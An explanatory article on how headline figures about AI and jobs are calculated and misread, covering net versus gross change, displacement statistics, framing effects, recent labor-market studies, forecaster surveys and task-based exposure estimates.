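# How headline figures about AI and jobs shape what the public and policymakers fear

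## What does a headline figure about AI and jobs measure?

Researchers, consultancies, international bodies and newspapers use headline figures to sum up how AI has affected employment or might affect it. Some figures give the total number of jobs gained or lost, while others give the percentage of jobs "exposed" to AI or the share of employers who plan to cut staff. Their methods differ widely. The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that hosts the annual Davos meeting, builds its job totals from a survey of employers, while exposure percentages usually come from lists of the tasks that make up each occupation. News stories often report the number without explaining the method, so readers may not know what it measures.

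### One economy, five true headlines

In a hypothetical economy of 100 million jobs, AI leads employers to cut 8 million jobs and create 14 million others over five years. Nothing else changes, so the economy ends with 106 million jobs. Five newspapers could each report this differently.

| Headline | What the figure is | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds 6 million jobs | Net gain | 14 million − 8 million |
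| AI destroys 8 million jobs | Gross loss | The cuts alone |
| AI destroys 8% of jobs | Percentage | 8 million ÷ 100 million |
| AI creates or destroys 22 million jobs | Count of all changes | 14 million + 8 million |
| AI destroys 1.6 million jobs a year | Yearly rate | 8 million ÷ 5 |

All of these figures are true, but they are not interchangeable. A reader who knows the total number of jobs can convert 8 million to 8% and back. But the net gain alone isn't enough to work out the losses, because an economy that created 30 million jobs and destroyed 24 million would also have gained 6 million.

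Gross change counts jobs lost and jobs created separately, while net change is jobs created minus jobs lost. In the United States, net change is usually close to zero even when gross change is in the millions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), a quarterly count compiled from employers' unemployment-insurance records, growing or newly opened private workplaces added 7.4 million jobs between December 2025 and March 2026. Shrinking or closing workplaces lost 7.3 million, leaving a net gain of 88,000. In the quarter to June 2025, gross gains were larger, at 7.6 million, but the net result was a loss of 295,000.

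Even a gross figure offsets some hires against departures. The Bureau compares each workplace's headcount at the start and end of the quarter, so an office that lets ten bookkeepers go and hires ten programmers shows neither a loss nor a gain. If AI changes the mix of work inside offices more than it changes their size, much of that change will not appear in the series.

### Jobs lost and people displaced

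A net gain subtracts the 8 million lost jobs from the 14 million new ones. The new jobs make up for the lost ones in the national total, but may not for the people who lost theirs. Displacement is the loss of a particular worker's job because the work is done another way.

Official statistics define displacement more broadly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished the position. None of these reasons is specific to technology. The Bureau counted 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 to 2025, of whom 3.3 million had been with their employer for at least three years. About two-thirds of that longer-serving group had work again in January 2026. Among those who had moved from one full-time job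 to another, about 49% earned as much as before or more, and the rest earned less. A net total of jobs gained and lost doesn't show how many people were displaced, how many found work again, or how their pay changed.

Workers also value their jobs for reasons other than pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to give up their job. One in five would have stayed even if offered 120% of their salary. Answers to a hypothetical offer are weak evidence, but they suggest that some jobs matter more to the people who hold them than others, a difference that a count of jobs doesn't measure.

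Jobs can also disappear without displacing anybody, because an employer may leave a post empty when its holder quits. In October 2026 about 2.1% of US employees quit, a rate that would mean 2.1 million resignations a month in the invented economy. The 8 million cuts come to about 133,000 a month. If enough of the resignations happened to come from the posts being cut, employers could make every cut without any dismissals. The harm would then fall on people who later looked for those jobs and found no vacancy.

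### What eight million should be set beside

Workers leave jobs and employers end them all the time, with or without AI. In October 2026, US employers hired 5.4 million people while 5.2 million left their jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Of those who left, 3.3 million quit and 1.6 million were laid off or discharged; most of the rest retired, died, became disabled or moved to another site of the same firm. Payrolls grew by just 144,000 that month, according to the Bureau's monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026). In all of 2025, the Bureau counted 63.0 million hires and 62.8 million departures, including 21.2 million layoffs and discharges.

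US employers lay off or discharge roughly 8 million people in five months. Comparing that number directly with the invented economy's loss of 8 million over five years would make the loss look too small, because the United States has about 164 million people in work and the invented economy has only 100 million jobs. The table below therefore applies recent US rates to the invented economy for five years.

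| Comparison | US rate | Same rate in the invented economy, over five years | 8 million as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who leaves a job | 3.3% a month | 198 million | 4% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.1% a month | 66 million | 12% |
| Displaced workers | About 4.5% in three years | 7.5 million | 106% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from what each survey counts. A layoff or discharge is any departure the employer initiates, for any reason, and one person can go through several in a year. The displacement survey asks people about the past three years and counts only those whose workplace closed or moved, whose work ran short or whose position was eliminated.

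Which row matters depends on the question. The first two rows help show whether the labor market could absorb the change, and they are fairly reassuring. The third is closer to what someone needs to know to judge how many people will lose a job through no choice or fault of their own. If every one of the 8 million cuts displaced a worker, on top of the displacement that would have happened anyway, the normal number of displaced workers would roughly double. Readers who see only a loss in millions, with no comparison, could come away with either impression.

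### The total underneath a percentage

A percentage is a share of some total, called the denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the impression a figure gives as much as the number itself does. Suppose an economy with 100 million jobs loses 8 million of them, and 5 million of those cuts fall on its 20 million office jobs. Office workers then lose 25% of their jobs, while everyone else loses 3 million out of 80 million, or just under 4%. The national figure of 8% is correct, but it is about a third of the rate for office workers and twice the rate for everyone else.

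Averages over industries can hide harm concentrated in one occupation especially well. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a study of unemployment risk by occupation, gives the example of secretaries, who work in nearly every industry but dominate none. A technology that automated their tasks might barely change any industry's average, even if the consequences for secretaries as a group were severe.

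Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If a bookkeeper's job consists of ten equally weighted tasks and AI could help with six, the job is 60% exposed. A headline such as "45% of jobs exposed" also depends on how exposed a job must be before it counts. An economy of 100 million jobs could have 45 million above that threshold and still lose only 8 million in five years. An exposure figure doesn't show when jobs might be affected, or whether AI would replace a bookkeeper or help one finish early.

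### Best guesses and scenarios

Now suppose that the five years lie in the future and that the 8 million is a forecast. An unconditional forecast is a best guess overall, with every possibility taken into account. A conditional forecast states what would follow if a particular scenario came true. An economist might think that there is a 20% chance of rapid AI adoption, which would destroy 20 million jobs, and an 80% chance of slow adoption, which would destroy 5 million. Both of those are conditional forecasts. The unconditional forecast is their average, weighted by probability:

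0.2 × 20 million + 0.8 × 5 million = 8 million.

A journalist who reports that AI "could destroy 20 million jobs" quotes the economist's number correctly but leaves out the condition attached to it and the four-in-five chance that the condition will not be met. The unconditional figure of 8 million can also mislead, though less obviously. Neither scenario involves a loss of 8 million jobs, so a government that prepared for exactly that number would be preparing for an outcome the economist does not expect.

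### Same facts, different wording

Psychologists and political scientists study differences of this sort as "framing", but they have used the term in different senses, two of which matter here. Druckman (2001) complained in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* that scholars had not agreed on what a framing effect is, even though many were already treating such effects as evidence of citizens' incompetence.

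Equivalence frames are different wordings of the same fact. "AI will destroy 8% of today's jobs" and "92% of today's jobs will survive AI" are logically the same, so a person who worries at one and relaxes at the other is responding to something besides the information. An emphasis frame stresses one true part of a subject over another, as when one article leads with the 8 million jobs lost and another with the 14 million created. Because these articles give different information, their readers can reasonably form different opinions, although either reader may end up with a lopsided picture.

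Forecasts of AI unemployment can also differ in whether they give a percentage for each industry. In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared a factor frame, which lists the industries that will lose jobs, with a probability frame, which adds a percentage for each. They found that the percentages made AI seem less threatening. For the invented economy, a factor frame would be "AI will destroy 8% of jobs, including jobs in offices, shops and transport." A probability frame would be "AI will destroy 8% of jobs, including jobs in offices (5%), shops (2%) and transport (1%)."

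These wordings are not strictly equivalent, because the percentages add information. They are also easy to misread. The 5% for offices is a share of all jobs in the economy, so a reader who takes it to mean that one office job in twenty will be lost understates the danger to office workers by a factor of five.

### How much worry is the right amount?

People hold at least two beliefs about AI and job loss. Societal risk perception is how much job loss they expect in the economy, and personal risk perception is how likely they think they are to lose their own job. Jacobs, for instance, measured how exposed workers thought their own jobs were separately from what they thought AI would do to society.

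People's expectations of AI's effect on workers in general often differ from their expectations for themselves, but the difference doesn't necessarily show denial. In *Substance or Spectacle?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, Ford (2026) analyzed answers that about 5,100 employed Americans gave to the Pew Research Center in December 2022. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next twenty years, while 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford argues that this gap cannot establish bias. Showing that workers underrate their own risk would require knowing their true risk, which nobody has observed and which varies from one worker to the next. In the invented economy, a nurse who puts the national loss at 8% and her own risk at 4% has made no error. The Pew question is also a poor measure of perceived risk, because a "major impact"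 need not be bad or involve losing a job.

When people give probabilities, a survey can reveal inconsistencies in their answers. In work on the fear of terrorism, Fischhoff and colleagues used a national survey from November 2001 that asked Americans how likely each of eight risky events was to happen to them within a year, and how likely it was to happen to the "average American". In a random sample, the average answer about oneself should be close to the average answer about the average person. For example, 20 million office workers at 25% and 80 million others at just under 4% average out to 8%. If everyone in the invented economy put the national risk at 8% and their own at 2%, some of them would have to be wrong, though the survey could not identify which.

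Consistent beliefs can still be mistaken. Calibration is how well the risk that people perceive, or that a policy assumes, fits the evidence. It can fail in three ways, and one person can make all three mistakes. Suppose that two of the five years have passed, employers have cut 1 million jobs, and 7 million cuts are still to come, most of them in offices. A man who believes that AI has already destroyed 3 million jobs is too worried about present effects. If he also thinks the total will stop at 4 million, he is not worried enough about expected future effects. And if he pictures truck drivers losing their jobs, he is wrong about who is affected, and would be even if both his totals were right.

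These errors do not cancel out. Telling him that few jobs have been lost so far would correct the first but could easily make the second worse. The error about the future is also the hardest to establish, because until the five years are over, his expectation can only be checked against a forecast.

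## What has AI done to employment so far, and what do forecasters expect?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to a mass public. Four years later, the US unemployment rate is 4.0%, and most economists who look for AI-driven job losses across whole economies don't find them. They do find that young workers in occupations exposed to AI are struggling, but they disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

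### National totals

US payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) described the figure as jobs cut, but it is a net change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so its survey can't reliably distinguish a loss of 6,000 from the expected gain.

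Unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4% in November because the labor force shrank, not because more people found work. The labor force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, lost about 178,000 people that month and has lost a million over the past year, as Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Low immigration is a simpler explanation for at least part of the slowdown than AI driving people out of the labor force. The economist Dean Baker, quoted by Xinhua (2026) in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, argued that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. The participation rate, which is the labor force as a share of the population aged 16 and over, was 61.8% in November and has hardly moved since January.

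AI also adds jobs to these totals. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers to add 13,000 in November.

National job totals reflect many things besides AI, so economists usually compare occupations. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, the occupations most exposed to it should be falling behind the rest. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, looked for this in US job advertisements for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Overall hiring had slowed since late 2022, but they found little sign of a separate decline due to AI. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less among workers in more exposed occupations.

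### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees at any time, from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. The researchers concluded that there was no sign of widespread displacement.

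Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. In the two most exposed groups their employment fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022. They have 89, which is 19% fewer:

1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19%.

The 19% in the study's headline result is a gap between two groups of young workers, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had stayed flat instead of growing, the same losses would have produced a gap of 11%. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave, and few of the people affected were displaced.

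When the study first appeared in August 2025, its headline figure was a relative fall of 13%. That figure came from a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting a firm's whole workforce. The same model gave 16% when rerun with data to September 2025. The 2026 version leads instead with the simple comparison above, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. Someone who remembers 13% and now reads 19% may think the gap has grown by six points in a year, but it grew by four on a consistent measure.

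A fall this large barely changes total employment because the group is small. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab puts workers aged 22 to 25 at 7.4% of employment in a similar ADP sample. Even if all of them had worked in the most exposed occupations, an 11% fall would have cut total employment by only about 0.8%. Employment has fallen substantially among young software developers and customer service staff but grown among young home health aides.

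### Did AI cause the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline. The most serious objection to an AI explanation is timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, mostly before ChatGPT's release. On their account, employers had already stopped hiring, and employment fell later as people left and nobody replaced them. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) compared advertisements for junior and senior staff in exposed occupations. Junior postings fell further, but the gap began to open in 2021–22 and did not shift abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. Differences in how well occupations suited remote work accounted for the apparent effect of its release.

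Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of this. The gap they found persists when they control for remote work and for exposure to higher interest rates. By November 2022 the exposed occupations had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline took them below it. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it as a helper. But the researchers concede that the gap narrows when they control for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

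A hiring slump that began in early 2022 is a good explanation for the early part of the gap. In a February 2026 update, with the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. The slump is a weaker explanation for why the gap was still widening in June 2026.

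A more direct test is whether firms that use AI hire fewer young people. Humlum and Vestergaard ran this test in Denmark in 2025. They found a similar fall in early-career employment but no correlation between that fall and firms' adoption of generative AI, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). If AI were the cause, the fall should have been steeper at the firms that had adopted it.

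Newer Danish evidence is less reassuring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, matches a survey of firms' technology use to monthly wage records. Firms that adopted AI tend to be larger and to employ more people in exposed occupations, so the paper compares each firm with its own previous employment trend. Firms that first used AI in 2023 fell further behind that trend than non-adopters did, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. The whole difference came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. In exposed occupations the shortfall was 25%, against 7% in others.

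These firms employ too few people to affect Danish employment as a whole, and Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries to adoption. Firms also don't adopt AI at random, and a small firm that was already planning to hire less might have been quicker to try it. Still, the Danish data are no longer clear evidence against an AI effect, because an effect that nearly doubled in less than a year would have been easy to miss in 2025.

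### What workers say has happened to them

In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, Dixon reports a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed US adults, conducted between July 30 and August 4, 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labeling data for AI systems, and about 9% said they had won a promotion they connected with AI. Dixon, a sociologist and self-described pessimist about AI, was surprised that so few reported losing a job.

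The United States had 163.6 million people in work in October 2026, and 3% of them is 4.9 million. That estimate is based on fewer than 40 survey respondents who said yes. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, which gives a range of 3.4 to 6.5 million people. YouGov recruits respondents from a panel of volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

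The same arithmetic turns the 6% into 9.8 million new jobs, but subtracting the jobs lost to produce a headline about a net gain of 4.9 million would be meaningless, because YouGov interviewed only people with jobs. Anyone who lost a job to AI and was still out of work was missing from the 3%, while people who had found new AI jobs and still held them could all appear in the 6%.

Even so, the 4.9 million estimate may be too high. It is about two-thirds of the 7.4 million workers displaced for any reason from 2023 to 2025, although Dixon's question covers a slightly longer period. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. Surveys tend to overestimate rare events because most respondents haven't experienced them and could say yes by mistake. If one worker in a hundred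 misread Dixon's question or wrongly blamed AI for a layoff, those errors would account for a third of the 3%.

The survey also misses the kind of harm with the best evidence, because a 23-year-old who can't find a first programming job has no lost job to report. The 3% is therefore close to useless as a count of jobs destroyed, but Dixon's results are decent evidence that workers rarely blame AI for losing a job, and that such losses are much rarer than workers fear. The average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026).

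AI can also take over work without ending anyone's job. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said AI now handled at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. A contractor who loses a few hours a week this way may earn noticeably less, but would not be counted as having lost a job.

### What forecasters expect

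Karger and colleagues ran the most thorough survey of expectations so far, collecting answers between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The respondents were 69 academic economists, 52 AI experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study.

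Each respondent first gave unconditional forecasts for the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They then read three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030, estimated how likely each was, and forecast the economy again assuming it came true. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not firms use it. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The table gives examples from each scenario and the average probability economists assigned to it.

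| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Complete half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Complete almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive anywhere that people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers | 14% |

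The other groups gave similar odds. Their unconditional forecasts were also modest. The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-term forecasts, and expected labor force participation to fall slightly. Economists explained that firms take years, sometimes decades, to reorganize around a new technology, that the population is aging, and that shortages of power and chips would hold AI back.

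In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% and much lower participation by 2050.

| Labor force participation | Rate |
|---|---|
| Actual, November 2026 | 61.8% |
| Congressional Budget Office projection for 2050 | 62.2% |
| Economists' unconditional forecast for 2050 | About 58% |
| Economists' forecast for 2030, rapid scenario | 59.1% |
| Economists' forecast for 2050, rapid scenario | 55% |

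The study's most quotable number, 10 million lost jobs, comes from the last row. Participation falls by about 7 percentage points, and respondents attributed roughly half of that, or 3.5 points, to AI. Each point represents about 2.76 million people, so 3.5 points is a little under 10 million.

This is a conditional forecast, for a scenario to which economists gave a 14% chance by 2030. That is not the chance that 10 million jobs will ever be lost, because AI could reach the same level in 2033 and still have 17 years to affect employment by 2050. The estimate is also very uncertain. Economists' 80% range for labor force participation in the rapid scenario ran from 45.5% to 61%, so the losses could be slight, or fewer than half of adults could remain in the labor force.

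Labor force participation is also an imperfect measure of lost jobs, because people who lose a job and keep looking for work are still in the labor force, while people who retire early leave it without being displaced. The 10 million figure is best read alongside the forecast of 6% unemployment in the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues describe the fall in participation in the unconditional forecast as consistent with an aging population, but the Congressional Budget Office, which also accounts for aging, expects almost no fall by 2050. At 2.76 million people per percentage point, the gap between its 62.2% and the economists' 58% is more than 11 million people. The economists may be more pessimistic than the Office about aging or immigration, or they may have included some of AI's effect in the decline they expected anyway. Either way, the estimate of 10 million depends on how respondents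 divided the decline between AI and other causes, which no data can yet check.

### Economists and the public on policy

The respondents also judged six policies. Economists strongly preferred help aimed at workers who lose their jobs. A retraining program had the support of 71.8% of them, and they expected it to raise participation by one percentage point in the rapid scenario, but they gave the government a 10% chance of introducing it. A job guarantee, under which the government would offer work to anyone who wanted it, had the support of 13.7% of economists and 57.1% of the public. The groups were closer on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which 37.4% of economists and 47.9% of the public supported.

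The public wanted stronger measures than economists did, even though it put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress slightly lower, at 59% compared with 61%. Part of the disagreement may be about what a policy is for. Economists predicted that a basic income would lower labor force participation by two percentage points. That is a drawback for someone who wants to keep people in work, but it could be the purpose of the policy for someone who expects there to be less work to go around.

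### If AI progresses faster than the forecasters assumed

Respondents finished answering in February 2026, and AI has improved quickly since. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is close to what the slow scenario described for 2030. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This does not match the rapid scenario exactly, because that scenario also requires capable robots and costs no higher than a human's, but the estimate is far above 14%.

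A higher probability would raise expected job losses even if economists' other views stayed the same. As a rough guide, a 14% chance of losing 10 million jobs adds 1.4 million to the expected total, and a 50% chance adds 5 million.

Small effects so far are weak evidence against large ones later. Employers in the Danish and American data have adjusted mainly by hiring less, which takes years to show up in total employment. Improvements in AI can also leave a job intact for a long time and then end it. If AI can do nine of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, the firm still needs a bookkeeper, who may be more productive, but it may no longer need one once AI can do all ten.

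Experts disagree about whether many jobs would go that way. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement over long-run outcomes came less from differing beliefs about how fast AI would improve than from differing beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Faster progress would make the rapid scenario more likely, but economists would still have to work out whether participation in that scenario would be nearer 61% or 45.5%.

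## Where do the percentages of jobs exposed to AI come from?

Exposure percentages come from people, or sometimes an AI model, reading job descriptions and judging which parts of the work a machine could do. Unlike the figures that Karger and colleagues collected, they are not forecasts of employment. The best known dates from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, when two Oxford researchers put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation.

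### From a list of tasks to a percentage

Most of the figures start with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes roughly a thousand occupations by their tasks and the abilities they require. Raters decide for each task whether AI could do it or speed it up. Researchers then add up the ratings within each occupation, set a threshold above which an occupation counts as exposed, and count the people who work in the exposed occupations.

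The percentage of jobs counted as exposed depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a town has 500 workers in three occupations, each made up of ten equal tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Tasks AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 300 | 2 of 10 |
| Bookkeepers | 100 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooks | 100 | 0 of 10 |

If a job counts as exposed when AI could do at least half of its tasks, only the bookkeepers qualify, and 20% of the town's jobs are exposed. If one task in ten is enough, the nurses qualify too, and the figure is 80%. A researcher who drops the threshold and counts tasks instead gets 24%:

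(300 × 2 + 100 × 6) ÷ (500 × 10) = 24%.

### The 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, rated whole occupations rather than single tasks, adapting a method that economists had used to estimate how many jobs could move abroad. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and gave each a 1 if they believed state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. They labeled only the occupations they felt surest about.

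That left more than 600 without a label. Frey and Osborne expected machines to struggle for another decade or two with awkward physical work, creativity and dealing with people. They picked nine O*NET variables that measure how much of this an occupation demands, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Then they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to predict the labels from the nine variables. The program gives each occupation a score, f, and turns it into a probability:

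P(automatable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%.

To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labeled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It averaged 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own labels. If they misjudged what machines could do, the classifier's predictions would repeat their mistakes.

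Finally, Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 0.7. The 702 occupations they covered employed 138 million Americans in 2010, and the high-risk ones employed 47% of them, or about 65 million people. All of an occupation's workers count toward that total if its probability is 0.71, but none do if it is 0.69.

Frey and Osborne's paper, published in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2017, describes the jobs in its 47% figure as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". It does not account for future wages, the price of machines, regulation or any new jobs, and Frey and Osborne write, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." But readers had some reason to take the 47% as a forecast, because the paper also treats the probabilities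 as a rough timeline and finds that computers are likely to replace most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff in a first wave.

### One hundred bookkeepers

The classifier gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of being automatable. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They considered group work and face-to-face contact hard to automate, and in US survey data only 24% of bookkeeping clerks did their job with neither. The share was 4% among retail salespeople, to whom the classifier gave a 92% probability.

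If 100 bookkeepers are rated as an occupation, they all get the same 98% score, which is above the 70% cutoff, so all 100 count as high risk. Now suppose they are rated individually, and the 24 who work alone score 90% while the 76 who deal with clients or colleagues score 55%. Only 24 then count as high risk, although the bookkeepers, the machines and the cutoff are the same. If the cutoff drops to 50%, all 100 count again.

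Arntz and colleagues rated individual workers in 21 countries, using a survey that asks adults about their skills and what they do at work. The survey is run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They estimated how the 2013 probabilities varied with American workers' tasks, education, pay and other characteristics, then used the result to predict a probability for each worker in every country. At the same 70% cutoff, 9% of US jobs were at high risk. The average for the 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

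The 9% estimate is a fair correction to the idea that whole occupations vanish together, but it is less reassuring than it looks. It starts from the 2013 probabilities, so it isn't an independent estimate of what machines can do. Predictions from this kind of statistical model also tend to be less extreme than the numbers the model was fitted to. For that reason alone, many workers would probably have fallen below a cutoff as high as 70%, whatever their tasks.

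Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, carried out a similar exercise for the OECD in 32 countries. They used the Canadian part of the survey to match the 2013 labels to workers more closely, because it records occupations in finer detail (Quintini, 2019, conference slides). They estimated that 14% of jobs had a probability of automation of 70% or above. Another 32% fell between 50% and 70%, according to a press summary reposted by the research blog beSpacific.

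The summary also gives a figure of 210 million jobs at risk, without specifying which group this covers. If 210 million were 14% of all jobs, the 32 countries would have 1.5 billion jobs, more than their population. The figure only makes sense if it covers both groups, which together make up 46% of jobs. On that basis, the 14% is about 64 million jobs.

### Figures for generative AI

ChatGPT prompted a new round of estimates that set a much lower threshold for exposure. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without loss of quality. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. The team and a group of annotators experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models rated the work activities behind the tasks in O*NET, and GPT-4 separately rated the tasks themselves.

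A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, 0.5 if someone would first have to build software around the model, and 0 otherwise. On this scoring, 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. The 0.5 is a compromise, and the results depend heavily on it. By the human ratings, the share of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed is 3% if tasks that need extra software score 0, and 49% if they score 1. People and GPT-4 gave matching ratings about two-thirds of the time under the compromise scoring.

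The studies behind the 47% and 80% figures also identified different groups of workers. Frey and Osborne found that low-paid, less educated workers were most at risk. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure tended to rise with pay and was higher in jobs that involve programming and writing.

The International Monetary Fund's figures for jobs exposed to AI, 40% worldwide and 60% in advanced economies, come from its January 2024 staff paper, *Gen-AI*. The paper uses an existing index that links ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to the human abilities each occupation needs. *Gen-AI* counts an occupation as exposed if it scores above the median occupation. Half of all occupations are therefore exposed by definition, and the percentages are the shares of workers employed in that half. The figure is higher in advanced economies because a larger share of their workers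 have office and professional jobs. *Gen-AI* estimates that about half of the exposed jobs in those economies could benefit from AI.

Goldman Sachs published the figure of 300 million jobs in March 2023. Its economists estimated how much of each occupation's work generative AI could do, and converted the worldwide total into full-time jobs. The 300 million is therefore an amount of work. For example, if AI could do a quarter of the work of each of 1.2 billion people, the total would be 300 million full-time jobs, even though it could do nobody's whole job. In the United States, the economists classed 7% of jobs as ones AI would probably replace and 63% as ones it would help.

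*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) measures exposure as a share of wages. The researchers matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills used in 923 occupations and estimated that the tools could perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. A lawyer on $200,000 with a quarter of her work exposed adds as much to this total as a clerk on $50,000 whose entire job is exposed, so the 11.7% figure is a poor guide to how many people are affected. The researchers state that the index does not predict job losses.

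"The Iceberg Index" checked its method against data on where people use Anthropic's Claude models. It sorted the states into three groups by Claude use and again by exposure, and 69% landed in the same group both times, compared with about a third expected by chance. But the test covered only exposure in technology jobs, which accounts for 2.2% of wages. The result lends little support to the paper's estimate that 11.7% of wages are exposed, because most of that exposure is in administrative, financial and professional work.

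One of the most widely reported new measures of 2026 was Anthropic's "observed exposure", which Fortune (2026) and other outlets covered in March. A task counts if the 2023 raters thought a language model could speed it up and if people use Claude for it to a significant extent at work. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and tasks that it helps a person do get half weight. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were exposed in theory, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

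| Figure | What it counts | Out of | AI assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 47% | Jobs in occupations rated above 70% | US jobs in 2010 | Technology of 2013 and advances then expected |
| Arntz and colleagues, 9% | Jobs of workers rated at 70% or more | Jobs in 21 countries | Same as the 47% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 14% | Jobs of workers rated at 70% or more | Jobs in 32 countries | Same as the 47% |
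| Eloundou and colleagues, 80% and 19% | Jobs with at least 10% or 50% of tasks exposed | US jobs | Language models of early 2023, plus software built on them |
| Monetary Fund, 40% and 60% | Jobs in occupations above the median score | Jobs worldwide; jobs in advanced economies | Ten uses of AI listed before ChatGPT |
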